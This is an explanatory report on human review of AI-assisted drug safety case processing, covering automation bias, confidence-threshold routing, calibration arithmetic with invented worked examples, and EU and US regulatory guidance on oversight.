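# Human review and automation bias in AI-assisted drug safety case processing

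## How drug safety cases are processed and what reviewers are meant to catch

Pharmacovigilance, or drug safety monitoring, means detecting, assessing and preventing the harmful effects of medicines. New problems are often discovered only after a drug is on sale, and much of the early warning comes from doctors, nurses or patients who suspect that a medicine did harm and report it to the manufacturer or the regulator. Staff turn each report into a safety case, the structured record of one suspected side effect in one patient (formally an individual case safety report, or ICSR). In *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, Ball and Dal Pan (2022), two drug safety specialists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asked how much of this work a machine could take over. The FDA was then receiving nearly two million such reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand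 more directly from the public.

Software now does part of drug safety case processing. It reads the incoming documents, fills in fields, proposes codes and drafts text, and a human reviewer checks the result. This arrangement depends on reviewers noticing when the software is wrong. Researchers have run few experiments on drug safety reviewers, so much of what is known about how well people notice such errors comes from other fields.

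### One report, from email to regulator

In an invented example, a ward nurse in Lyon emails a drug company on Monday 2 March about a 68-year-old woman who began the company's new diabetes tablet twelve days earlier. The woman came in through the emergency department on Saturday, vomiting, and is still on the ward. Her blood creatinine has risen sharply and the doctors have diagnosed acute kidney injury. She also takes ibuprofen for a bad knee. In the last line of the email, the nurse mentions an itchy rash that the woman had in the first week of treatment and that has since cleared.

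The first step is intake, where someone decides whether the email is a case. According to Ball and Dal Pan, a case needs an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, an adverse reaction and a suspect product. The nurse's email has all four. In the European Union, the reporting clock starts as soon as anyone at the company has this minimum information, according to the trade outlet Pharma Now, so a week in a sales representative's inbox counts towards the deadline. Wrongly deciding that an email is not a case is the most damaging mistake at this stage, because nobody later in the process will see it.

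Intake staff also look for duplicates, since the hospital pharmacist may have reported the same woman's case. It is not entirely clear how much a missed duplicate matters. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) is a consensus report by regulators, companies and academics convened by the Geneva-based Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). It includes a worked case in which duplicates create false safety signals or hide true ones (a signal is information that suggests a new link between a drug and an event). However, its chapter on risk rates missed duplicates in a very large database as having little or no consequence for patients.

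At data entry, someone copies the patient's age, dates, doses, other medicines, laboratory values, and events into separate fields. Small errors can change the meaning of the case. If the ibuprofen is left out, a later reader loses the most obvious alternative explanation, since ibuprofen can itself harm the kidneys. A mistyped start date can place the kidney injury before the first tablet, which would rule out the drug as the cause. The rash is the easiest detail to omit because it was minor, had already cleared up, and appeared at the bottom of the email.

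The coder then translates the nurse's words into MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary for adverse events. MedDRA has separate terms for "Acute kidney injury" and "Blood creatinine increased". There is some support for both in the email, but the doctors made a diagnosis, and the second term records only a laboratory finding. If the coder chooses the second term, an analyst who later counts kidney injuries under the new tablet will miss this case. Missing one case hardly matters, but the same choice across forty cases could hide a pattern.

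Two regulatory judgements follow. Seriousness is classified by outcome, such as death or hospitalisation, so the woman's hospital stay makes her case serious. Expectedness is whether the product's prescribing information already lists the reaction. Seriousness determines the deadline. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) requires companies to submit serious cases within 15 days and non-serious ones within 90; for clinical trials the limits are 7 and 15 days. The nurse's case is therefore due on 17 March. If a reviewer fails to correct a "non-serious" classification, the due date moves to 31 May and the company will unknowingly send an urgent report about ten weeks late.

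On its *EudraVigilance* page on electronic reporting, EMA asks companies for serious reactions from anywhere in the world but for non-serious ones only from within the European Economic Area. If the email had come from São Paulo, wrongly marking the case "non-serious" would have kept it out of the European database altogether. Whether a reaction was expected has less effect on timing for drugs on sale in the EU. An older table on the website of HALMED, the Croatian regulator, applies the 15- and 90-day deadlines to expected and unexpected reactions alike. Expectedness matters more in trials, where sponsors report suspected *unexpected* serious reactions.

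The narrative, a short prose account of the case, comes next, followed by the checks. At quality control, a second person compares the record with the source. At medical review, a physician reads the whole case and, where the rules require it, judges whether the drug probably caused the event. Staff may also write back to the nurse for missing details, such as kidney function before treatment. The company then submits the case electronically in E2B(R3), a message format that has been mandatory for the European database since 30 June 2022, according to EMA's *Electronic reporting to EudraVigilance* (2026). The message contains both the coded fields and the narrative. As Ball and Dal Pan point out, the narrative often contains valuable information that the fields lack, so a careful reader at the regulator may still find the rash there, although a search of the event codes will miss it.

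### What the software puts in front of the reviewer

By 2022 companies were assessing or developing AI for nearly all of these steps, from screening digital media for possible cases to writing narratives. Reviewers see different parts of the work depending on which step the software performs.

The usual data-entry screen shows the source document beside pre-filled fields. CIOMS describes a pharmaceutical company's trial of this design, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, a large language model released in 2023, to extract data from incoming documents. The system highlighted the key terms it had extracted in a redacted copy of the source, and people checked every output. It extracted an average of 69.4 data points per case, of which 2.4, or about one in 29, needed manual correction. Agreement with the expected answers varied by field and by source, from 85 to 100% in clinical study cases and from 60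 to 100% in cases from patient support programmes. A reviewer is therefore looking for a few wrong entries among many right ones, and has reason to be more suspicious of some fields than of others. If the 2.4 figure counts the corrections people made, it excludes any errors they missed.

For coding, the reviewer typically sees a suggested MedDRA term and can accept or replace it. ALIGN, a coding system built on large language models, reached 87 to 90% accuracy, according to a result cited in *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A person would have to correct the other 10 to 13 codes in every hundred.

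Draft narratives are harder to check because a fluent paragraph has no blank box to show that something is missing. Wu and colleagues warn that a machine-written summary can read well while omitting clinically important details or overstating the case against the drug. In the nurse's case, a draft might say that the tablet "caused" the kidney injury, or leave out the ibuprofen. Some systems add a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely an output is to be right. The score can guide what the reviewer checks, or determine whether anyone reviews the output at all.

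### In the loop, on the loop, in command

CIOMS takes its terms for human oversight from the European Commission's ethics guidelines on AI. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. In the case of the nurse's email, a reviewer would confirm or change the software's entries before the case moves on. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. Cases may then go through without individual sign-off while someone tracks error rates or inspects a selection. Human-in-command is broader and covers oversight of the system's whole activity, including its legal, ethical and social effects, and the power to decide whether, when and how to use it. A head of drug safety exercises this power by, for example, allowing the extraction tool for journal articles but barring it from trial cases.

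A single project can involve all of these, and CIOMS acknowledges that sources draw the boundaries between them differently. As a general rule, it says some human oversight is always necessary, the amount should match the risk, and a company that leaves people out of a process must justify this with a risk assessment.

The definitions concern the *capability* to intervene, so a reviewer who clicks "confirm" on seventy fields without reading the email still counts as a human in the loop. CIOMS itself says that human review alone does not guarantee accurate output.

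### How a check can fail

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own check of the evidence. The CIOMS glossary treats it and automation complacency as overlapping effects in which attention is central. People pay too much attention to the automated output or monitor it too little, especially when other tasks compete for their time.

A reviewer makes a commission error by accepting a wrong suggestion. Suppose the extraction tool marks the nurse's case non-serious because the email describes the patient as "still on the ward" without using the word "hospitalised". The reviewer has the email open but confirms the entry anyway.

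An omission error is a failure to notice something because the machine did not point it out. Suppose instead that the tool lists the kidney injury but leaves out the rash. The reviewer checks every field the tool filled, finds each one right, and approves a case that is missing one of its two events. The reviewer can catch this error only by reading the email for information the tool left out.

A tired reviewer filling in a blank form might also have missed the rash, so a single case cannot show that the software caused the error. Showing that requires comparing reviewers who use the software with reviewers who do the same work without it.

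Confirmation bias differs from automation bias in that the first idea may be the reviewer's own. CIOMS defines it as giving more weight to data that support a preliminary assumption, while dismissing or failing to look for evidence against it. A physician who already believes that the new tablet is safe for the kidneys will blame the ibuprofen and not ask about kidney function before treatment, with or without software. The two biases can lead to opposite decisions. If the software correctly proposes "Acute kidney injury" and this physician changes it to "Dehydration", the physician has made a false correction, replacing a correct code with a wrong one, and automation bias has played no part. CIOMS therefore asks reviewers to question the software's output and also to stay open to the possibility that an unexpected output is right.

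Undue distrust is a general attitude toward the software, regardless of what it proposes. An oncology review, *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, uses the term algorithmic aversion for the undue rejection of AI advice and contrasts it with automation bias, the opposite failure. In drug safety, CIOMS traces mistrust to bad experiences with weak systems and to algorithms whose workings users cannot see. A distrustful reviewer retypes fields that were already correct, which wastes the time the software was meant to save and can introduce typing errors.

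### Why FDA specialists keep people in the process

Ball and Dal Pan, who wrote in their own names and not for the agency, rested their 2022 argument mainly on measured performance. Their yardstick was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the items a system flags that are right) and recall (the share of the items it should flag that it does flag):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

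A perfect system scores 1.0. They held that releasing output without human review would require a score close to that, with how close depending on the harm a mistake could do. Published industry systems scored well below this. One set of case-processing tools ranged from 0.36 for finding the sentences that describe the adverse event to 0.91 for identifying the reporter's occupation. A seriousness classifier scored between 0.76 and 0.79. A system with precision and recall both at 0.79 misses 21 of every 100 items it should find.

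They added a qualitative test. A system might be a candidate for full automation if experts could see no obvious pattern in its errors, and if those errors resembled disagreements between experts. Until a system passes, a person and machine together should do at least as well as the people-only process they replace.

That was before large language models had spread through the field, and an argument based on low scores weakens as scores rise. In August 2026 Wu and colleagues, an FDA group that again includes Ball, reached the same conclusion on partly different grounds. They call a task "computable" if one can define its inputs and outputs, specify the steps between them, and judge the result by reproducible criteria. By this standard, they consider completeness checks, duplicate detection and the extraction of structured information increasingly suitable for automation. They would leave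 experts to decide whether a drug caused an event in a particular patient, because experts weigh timing, other possible causes and pharmacology together in ways nobody has yet written down as a procedure. They also argue that an assessment has to convince a human expert, and that only people can judge whether it deserves trust.

The new measurements supporting this are limited. In a pilot on about 800 annotated FDA reports, a small model trained to extract safety concepts scored an F1 of 0.54, while Llama-4, a general model without that training, scored 0.42. The group offers the comparison only as an illustration, and it is a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026. The scores also fit poorly with the claim that extraction is ready for automation, although they depended on exactly where each extracted phrase began and ended, which is a stricter test than entering a patient's age in the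 correct field.

A second pilot, on a single series of cases, bears more directly on causality. A language model tended to call ambiguous cases assessable when human reviewers thought no reliable judgement was possible. But Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which human adjudicators fully agreed on a yes-or-no causality classification in only about 61% of cases. Much of medical review therefore has no settled answer that would show either the model or the reviewer to be wrong. Whether the nurse's patient was in hospital does have a definite answer, and a reviewer who lets the wrong one through has made a clear mistake.

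## Routing cases by model confidence: calculations and tests on past cases

A company that cannot check every machine output may use confidence-threshold routing to choose which ones a person checks. It sets a threshold, say 0.95, and sends outputs with lower confidence scores to a reviewer. The rest enter the database without individual review.

If the software marks the nurse's case "non-serious" with a score of 0.97, no one reads the case, and the company sends the report about ten weeks late. If the score were 0.90, a reviewer would open the email and could notice that the woman was still on the ward. Routing therefore works only if the software's mistakes tend to get low scores and reviewers correct the mistakes that reach them.

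### Where the score comes from

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers. It computes a raw number for each answer, and a standard formula converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The highest probability usually serves as the confidence score. *LiSA*, a system that searches the medical literature for serious side effects, includes such a classifier. Medical reviewers labelled 7,776 sentences from PubMed, a database of medical abstracts, as "serious", "important medical event" or "none", and the developers trained language models to reproduce the labels. The confidence score from such a model estimates how likely a medical reviewer would be to choose the same label. These labels don't quite match the regulatory definition, since US rules count an important medical event as serious in its own right.

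Large language models write their answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a probability given the text before it. If a model writes a MedDRA term in three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99, their product, 0.87, is the probability that the model would produce that wording. A correct answer can get a low score because several common wordings, such as "kidney failure" and "renal failure", divide the probability between them.

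Token probabilities also vary with the subject. *Does one size fit all?* compared four language models on 600 sentences from patient safety event reports, which cover incidents such as falls and medication mix-ups and so lie outside drug safety proper. It measured perplexity, which is higher when the model finds the words less predictable. A perplexity of 66 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 66 equally likely tokens. One model, MedAlpaca-7B, averaged 66.3 on medication and fluid events but 180.0 on errors in patient identification and documentation. The models were small and are now old, the identification category had only 18 sentences, and perplexity does not measure whether a model extracts information correctly. Still, a single cut-off on raw token probabilities could send most of one category to reviewers and little of another for reasons unrelated to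 accuracy.

Companies whose commercial model does not disclose token probabilities can instead run the model ten times on the same email, with some randomness in its choice of words, and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence score. If nine of the ten runs answer "serious", the score is 0.9. This takes ten times the computing, and a model that misreads "still on the ward" the same way every time will get a score of 1.0 for a wrong answer.

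A second model can also supply the score by doing the same task separately, with agreement between the two treated as a sign of confidence. Suppose each model gets seriousness wrong in 5% of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about 0.3% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If half of each model's mistakes fall on the same cases, about 2.6% are wrong. Models that learned from similar text may well share mistakes, so a company has to measure the overlap before it relies on agreement.

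The tone of an answer cannot reliably replace any of these. *Confident but unsupported*, an audit of language models on drug-induced liver injury, warns that fluent answers can sound decisive when the evidence is weak or missing. A model may cite real records but overstate what they show, or treat a failure to find evidence of harm as a sign that the drug is safe.

Wu and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty inherent in the data from uncertainty caused by the limits of what the model has learned. If the nurse had written only that the woman "was seen at the hospital", more training would not help the model determine whether she was admitted, and somebody would have to write back and ask. If the email is clear but uses an abbreviation that the model has rarely encountered, a reviewer can resolve the uncertainty in seconds. A single score of 0.7 doesn't show the reviewer which kind of uncertainty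 to expect.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match its actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 95% of the outputs it scores 0.95 are right. To check this, a company runs the model on past cases not used in training, groups the outputs by score, and counts how many in each group match the reference standard, which is the set of answers it treats as correct. If 1,000 outputs score close to 0.95 and only 900 are right, the model is overconfident in that range, and the company can replace 0.95 with 0.90.

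There are smoother ways to make the same adjustment. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into observed accuracy, while isotonic regression fits a staircase that can rise but never fall. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw numbers by a constant before converting them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the raw number for answer i, the sum runs over all possible answers, and T is the constant. If the raw numbers are 4 for "non-serious" and 1 for "serious", T = 1 gives "non-serious" a probability of 0.95 and T = 2 gives it 0.82. The developer picks the T that best fits the past cases.

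For a yes-or-no decision, temperature scaling changes the scores but not their order, so it cannot help if the wrong outputs are scattered evenly among the right ones. A model that gives every output a confidence of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated but useless for routing, because no threshold separates its right outputs from its wrong ones.

Summary figures such as the expected calibration error can also mislead. This error is the average gap between score and accuracy across all groups, weighted by group size, and it ignores whether scores are too high or too low. A low average can hide large gaps among the highest scores, where routing needs accurate scores because nobody will review those outputs.

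### How many errors are left

Suppose software classifies 10,000 cases as serious or non-serious and gets 500 of them wrong. With the confidence threshold at 0.95, the company releases 6,000 cases without review, and 60 of these (1%) are wrong. The other 4,000 go to reviewers, and 440 of these (11%) are wrong.

How many errors remain depends on two numbers that describe the reviewers. The detection rate, d, is the share of the errors put before them that they find and correct. The false-correction rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that they change into wrong ones. If N is the number of cases reviewed and e is the share that were wrong beforehand, then

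residual errors = N·e·(1−d) + N·(1−e)·f

Reviewers miss N·e·(1−d) errors and introduce N·(1−e)·f new ones. With d = 80% and f = 0.5%, they miss 88 of the 440 errors and introduce errors into about 18 of the 3,560 correct outputs. The 60 errors in cases released without review bring the total to about 166.

Under full review, a person checks all 10,000 cases. The table compares the results, with f at 0.5% throughout.

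| Arrangement | Errors in unreviewed cases | Errors missed in review | False corrections | Errors left (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, d = 80% | 60 | 88 | 18 | 166 |
| Full review, d = 80% | 0 | 100 | 48 | 148 |
| Full review, d = 60% | 0 | 200 | 48 | 248 |

At the same detection rate, full review leaves 18 fewer errors than routing but requires 6,000 more reviews, or about 330 for each error avoided. If checking every case lowers the detection rate to 60%, full review leaves 82 more errors than routing. Full review leaves fewer errors only if its reviewers detect more than about 76% of them.

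That break-even point assumes that reviewers with the shorter queue still detect 80% of errors. Their detection rate might differ from that of colleagues who check everything, because they have fewer than half as many cases and one in nine is wrong instead of one in twenty. But if both groups detect errors at the same rate, full review leaves fewer errors as long as that rate is above about 50%. The 6,000 extra cases contain 60 errors and 5,940 correct outputs. At f = 0.5%, reviewers spoil about 30 of the correct outputs, so they have to find at least 30 errors to break even. The case for routing on quality grounds therefore depends on whether a longer queue with a lower proportion of errors makes people worse at spotting them. If it does not, routing saves labour but is somewhat less accurate.

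The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally easy to spot. The 60 released errors all had high scores from the software, and whatever misled the software may mislead people too. The word "hospitalised" never appears in the nurse's email, for example, which could also mislead a hurried reviewer. If reviewers found only 40% of these high-scoring errors and still found 80% of the others, full review would leave about 172 errors, slightly more than routing would.

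Another simplification is treating each case as one decision, when a real case has dozens of fields. If each of seventy fields had a 0.99 chance of being right, and errors were independent, the whole case would have only about a 49% chance of being error-free. In practice errors cluster, because a bad scan causes errors in many fields at once, so the real figure would probably be higher. Even so, a company that releases whole cases cannot treat a typical field score as the score for the case.

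Some errors are more harmful than others. Suppose 50 of the 500 errors are dangerous ones, in which a serious case is marked non-serious, and each counts as much as 20 ordinary errors. False corrections count as ordinary errors. If 15 of the 50 dangerous errors are among the released cases, routing leaves 22 of the 50 uncorrected at d = 80%, while full review at the same rate leaves 10. The break-even detection rate for full review then falls from 76% to 63%, because even inattentive reviewers would catch some of the dangerous errors that they would never see under routing. If only one of the 50 is among the released cases, the break-even rate is 78%. Both situations have 60 released errors in total, so a company that counts errors without sorting them by harm could not tell the two apart.

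### Choosing a threshold

Lowering the threshold releases more cases, and the added cases are more likely to be wrong. The next table extends the invented example, again with d = 80% and f = 0.5%.

| Release at or above | Cases released | Errors among them | Error rate among released cases | Errors left after review of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing released | 0 | 0 | – | 148 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 9 | 0.3% | 140 |
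| 0.95 | 6,000 | 60 | 1.0% | 166 |
| 0.90 | 8,000 | 200 | 2.5% | 269 |
| 0.80 | 9,500 | 380 | 4.0% | 406 |

Releasing the 3,000 highest-scoring cases without review gives a slightly better result than checking everything, because reviewers of those cases would find about 7 of the 9 errors but introduce errors into about 15 correct outputs. Releasing more cases than that adds errors quickly. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 spares reviewers 2,000 cases but leaves about 100 more errors.

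The table cannot show which row is best, because that depends on what a review costs and how much harm an error does. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, which for a calibrated score is 1 minus the score. Let r be the cost of reviewing it, C the harm if a wrong output goes uncorrected, and K the harm from a false correction. Review is worth its cost when

p·d·C > r + (1−p)·f·K

The left side is the harm that review can be expected to prevent. The right side is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the harm that review can be expected to cause. Solving for p gives the error probability above which a person should look:

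p > (r + f·K) / (d·C + f·K)

Suppose a check costs €0.50, with d and f as before. A wrong entry for the reporter's occupation might do €5 of harm, and so might a false correction of that field. By the formula, the company should then review the field when the error probability is above 13%, and can release outputs with scores of 0.87 and higher. Wrongly marking a serious case "non-serious" is far worse, costing say €1,000, while the opposite mistake costs perhaps €20 in unnecessary haste. The company should therefore review a "non-serious" output at any error probability above 0.075%. Hardly any scoring system could justify releasing such an output, since confirming an error rate that low would take thousands of cases with known answers. If a "serious" output is wrong, releasing it costs only the €20, whereas a reviewer's false correction to "non-serious" costs €1,000. On these figures, the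 company should release "serious" outputs with scores above about 0.74.

The euro amounts are invented, and a company would struggle to put a price on a late report. The ratios between the amounts matter more, and they differ so much that a single threshold for the whole case makes little sense. Even for one field, the right threshold can depend on the model's answer.

Accuracy can also differ between fields, so each field needs its own calibration. The same applies to each decision in screening journal articles. According to DIA Global Forum's *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, reviewers decide separately whether an abstract contains a reportable adverse event, whether it mentions pregnancy, and whether the full article matters for signal detection. Missing an adverse event may mean missing a legal deadline, while flagging an irrelevant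 article takes up an hour of someone's reading time.

### Tests on past cases

Celgene, a US drug company, trained and tested some of the earlier neural networks for judging seriousness. It drew a sample of 22,932 cases from more than 168,000 received in 2015 and 2016, covering a range of products, event codes and levels of seriousness, and drug safety experts labelled them. The developers trained the networks on 26,256 documents and tested them on 2,716 reports. The software matched the experts on whether an event was serious 83.0% of the time in post-marketing reports, 86.3% in medical literature and 92.9% in solicited reports, which come from sources such as clinical trials and patient support programmes.

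The networks read only free text and ignored tick boxes, so a complete system might do better on forms where the reporter has ticked "hospitalisation". Long reports were particularly difficult because the event and the words showing it was serious were often hundreds of words apart, and the network that assigned a reason for seriousness could not connect them. Celgene's developers concluded that people would always have to confirm the classification.

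To choose a threshold, a company needs the error rate at each score. An overall accuracy of 83% does not show how many cases it could release, because routing would work well if all the errors had scores below 0.7 but would fail if they were spread over the whole range.

It also needs test cases that resemble its daily work. In related work, Celgene used 20,000 cases, half of them serious. An even split gives the software plenty of examples of each kind, but it distorts the scores if the live mix is different. Suppose a model is well calibrated on the even split, but only 20% of live reports are serious. A score of 0.9 for "serious" means odds of 9 to 1 in the test set. In live use the odds are 9 × (0.2/0.8), or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.69. This assumes that each kind of report otherwise looks the same as in the test set. Recalibrating on a sample with the live mix corrects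 the scores.

Celgene later approved 126 tools for extracting and classifying case information. Each had to reach an F1 score of 75% and then pass an inspection with a 4% tolerance for errors. The inspectors examined outputs on which the software and the reference standard agreed, looking for places where both were wrong. The 4% limit therefore did not cover information that the software had missed. Celgene also applied the same two limits to every tool, whether it detected the reporter or judged seriousness. This was reasonable because Celgene intended a person to check every output, but it would be a weak basis for releasing any output unread.

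The more recent tests by Wu and colleagues show that the type of error matters for routing. In their pilot on extracting safety concepts, the general language model Llama-4 did worse than the smaller trained model on vaccine reports too, with an F1 score of 0.31 against 0.53. Llama-4 tended to give made-up start and end positions for phrases and to label phrases wrongly. An ordinary program can catch a made-up position by checking whether the text there matches the phrase, but it can't catch a patient's old illness labelled as a side effect in this way. Rule-based checks like this one can supplement a confidence score by sending outputs that fail them to a reviewer, however high the outputs scored.

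Their causality pilot is less encouraging. The model and the human reviewers largely agreed on clear cases at either extreme, but the model was overconfident mainly on ambiguous ones, which most need a low confidence score. The pilot examined the model's answers, not calibrated scores, but a company that relied on such a model's apparent certainty would route many ambiguous cases past the reviewers who would have stopped them.

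### Confident errors on new drugs and unfamiliar events

Calibration describes cases like those in the test set, but drug safety exists partly to find events unlike any of them. Kjoersvik and Bate (2022), in *Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance*, apply Nassim Taleb's term "black swan" to this problem, meaning an event that is unpredictable, has severe and widespread consequences, and looks predictable in hindsight. They regard finding previously implausible signals as a core part of pharmacovigilance that depends on processing incoming reports promptly and reliably. Software that handles ordinary cases well could still do harm if it made these rare cases harder to find.

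A classifier can be confidently wrong about a new kind of event because its probabilities must add up to 1 over the codes it can choose from. Suppose the new diabetes tablet damages the optic nerve in a few patients, but almost every eye complaint in the training cases was diabetic retinopathy, a common complication of diabetes. A report of sudden vision loss in one eye then gets the code "Diabetic retinopathy" with a score of 0.97, and the company releases it. Twelve such errors among 6,000 released outputs would raise the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but an analyst searching for cases of optic nerve damage with the tablet would find none.

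The cost formula above adds up the harm from each error separately, so twelve identical mistakes count no more than twelve unrelated ones. Unrelated mistakes are mostly a nuisance, so the formula understates the harm from identical ones, which can hide a signal.

A calibration test can miss the problem too. Suppose 1,000 outputs have a score of 0.95. Of these, 950 concern established drugs and 912 are right, while 50 concern a newly launched drug and 38 are right. Overall, 950 of the 1,000 are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated, but 24% of the outputs for the new drug are wrong. Testing that drug's outputs separately would reveal the higher error rate, but at launch the company has few cases to test with, and Wu and colleagues note that new drugs can bring adverse events for which no benchmark yet exists. Celgene had a milder version of this problem with its tool for identifying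 the reporter's country. Most of the training cases came from the United States, and the tool could not identify other countries until the developers retrained it.

One safeguard is to send some cases to a person whatever their score, such as every case for a drug in its first two years on sale. The rule should rest on facts that the software cannot get wrong. A rule to review every *unexpected* reaction would fail in the optic nerve example if the prescribing information already listed retinopathy, because the wrong code would make the event look expected. A rule based on launch date avoids this problem, but it gives no protection when an old drug turns out to have a new side effect. A company could also flag reports whose wording is unlike the training cases, although a report of vision loss in a diabetic patient might not look unusual.

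### Why past cases cannot supply the detection rate

Tests on past cases can estimate how often the software is wrong and where its errors fall on the confidence scale, but not d or f, because no reviewer corrects anything during the test. Old quality-control records are also of little help, because they show how well staff caught one another's mistakes, which may be quite different from the software's. Celgene's developers called for user studies to find out how much improvement, if any, their seriousness software would bring in practice.

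The gap matters because the results are sensitive to the detection rate. In the 10,000-case example, a fall in d from 80% to 60% under full review adds 100 errors. Routing lets through 60 errors, so even perfect scores would prevent fewer errors than inattentive checking could add. Routing may also change how people check, since it alters the number of cases in the queue and the share that are wrong. Showing the score beside each field could have a further effect. Only experiments with reviewers, or measurements of their work, can provide the missing numbers.

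Routing also makes later calibration harder. Before it begins, people have entered or checked an answer for every case. Afterwards, they do so only for outputs below the threshold, so the company gets no new data on accuracy above it. If a new product or a change in how nurses write their emails makes the high-scoring outputs less reliable, the cases in the review queue may not show it. To check that the threshold is still appropriate, the company has to keep reviewing a sample of the cases it releases.

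## Full and sampled quality review: guidance and sampling statistics

A company that keeps reviewing a sample of its released cases has to decide how many to check and what to do when it finds an error. Official documents on AI in drug safety give no figures for either decision. They tie the amount of human review to risk, and most are non-binding advice.

### What regulators ask for

In Europe, companies must follow good pharmacovigilance practice (GVP), the EU's rulebook for monitoring medicines. CIOMS notes that this applies whether or not they use AI, and that GVP treats safety case handling as a critical process. GVP uses "shall" for duties that come from EU law and "should" for advice on meeting them. Having a quality system is a duty. The module on case management advises companies to check stored data against the original report, but it does not require a second person to read every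 case. A company may therefore review only a sample of cases if it can defend that choice to an inspector.

EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI in the medicinal product lifecycle is not legally binding. It distinguishes uses with "high patient risk", where errors can affect patient safety, from uses with "high regulatory impact", where the output has a substantial effect on a regulatory decision. Companies remain responsible for validating and monitoring the models they use in pharmacovigilance. Neither label fits case processing neatly. One wrong seriousness field will rarely harm the patient in that case, who is usually already under treatment, but many such errors could delay a warning to other patients.

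The US counterpart, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), is a draft. Even a final version would not bind companies, because "should" in FDA guidance means recommended, not required. The draft mainly recommends that oversight be "commensurate with the AI model risk". That risk depends on how much the model's output influences a decision relative to other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be. A reviewer reduces the model's influence by reading the nurse's email before looking at the software's answer, but not by merely clicking "confirm".

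The draft covers AI that produces information for regulatory decisions, such as "processing for reporting postmarketing adverse drug experience information". It excludes tools for "operational efficiencies", such as internal workflows, provided they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. It probably covers a program that decides whether a case is serious, but probably not one that sorts incoming emails by language.

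The FDA guidance was still a draft in July 2026. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that high-level turnover had by then made it uncertain how fast the agency's AI strategy would move. The FDA drug centre's list of planned guidance includes electronic submission of post-marketing safety reports and, separately, software assurance for AI in manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI electronic safety report submissions and more*. Neither is clearly about human review of case processing.

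EMA and the FDA jointly issued ten principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. The principles also cover post-marketing safety work (JD Supra, *Model Behavior*). One calls for validation, risk mitigation and oversight in proportion to the context of use and the model's risk, according to in.gr's *10 αρχές καλής χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στα φάρμακα* (2026). The principles are not binding, and the FDA describes them as principles that industry "can consider" on its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. More EU guidance is due. European regulators and companies discussed AI again on 5 October 2026, in a forum that adds no binding requirements, according to ICT&health's *Zoektocht naar Europese regels voor AI in geneesmiddelenonderzoek*.

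### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act is binding law, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the duties on high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Oversight must fit the system's risk, autonomy and context, so Article 14 does not require a check of every output.

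Article 26(2) requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), *The EU AI Act*, an analysis for hospitals). Neither article sets an error detection rate that reviewers must meet, so a company could show that all its reviewers had taken a course on automation bias without knowing how many errors they catch.

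It is unsettled whether these duties cover case processing. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside conformity check under certain EU safety laws, which include medical device law but not medicines law. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses such as recruitment and emergency patient triage but not drug safety reporting. On this reading, the high-risk rules do not apply to software that fills in the nurse's case.

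The opposing argument is that the Act exists to prevent harm to health, which a tool that hides serious cases can cause. Dennstädt and colleagues place clinical decision support and patient triage in the high-risk class, but treat document indexing and translation as lower risk. Case processing software does work similar to indexing, but its errors can have consequences like those of triage errors. How the software is used can also change its classification, since it might become a medical device if the company let it advise the ward on whether to stop the tablet. CIOMS expects that companies will need to assess each system carefully, with legal advice where appropriate.

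There is more time to settle the question than companies expected. In June 2026, Dennstädt and colleagues still gave August 2026 as the date when the high-risk duties would become enforceable. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force on 27 July. The law moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

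### The CIOMS scheme

The most detailed advice on reviewing AI in drug safety comes from CIOMS, a non-governmental organisation with no power to enforce it. In *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*, a talk on the draft report, EMA official Durand (2025) noted that the report's views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of their employers. The report still carries some weight because regulators and companies wrote it together and 46 organisations sent more than 1,000 comments.

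Under the scheme, a company first works out what harm an undetected error could do, how likely it is and how easily someone would notice it later. New substances, clinical trial cases, public health emergencies and software whose output nobody checks all call for more caution.

At launch, the company has people review a high percentage of outputs. As evidence of good performance builds up, the company may gradually reduce the "frequency, amount (e.g. number of samples) or depth" of the checks. For example, it might sample monthly instead of weekly, take 300 cases instead of 1,000, or check only the event code and seriousness instead of all seventy fields. The evidence must come from indicators chosen in advance and from experts who examine samples of the output.

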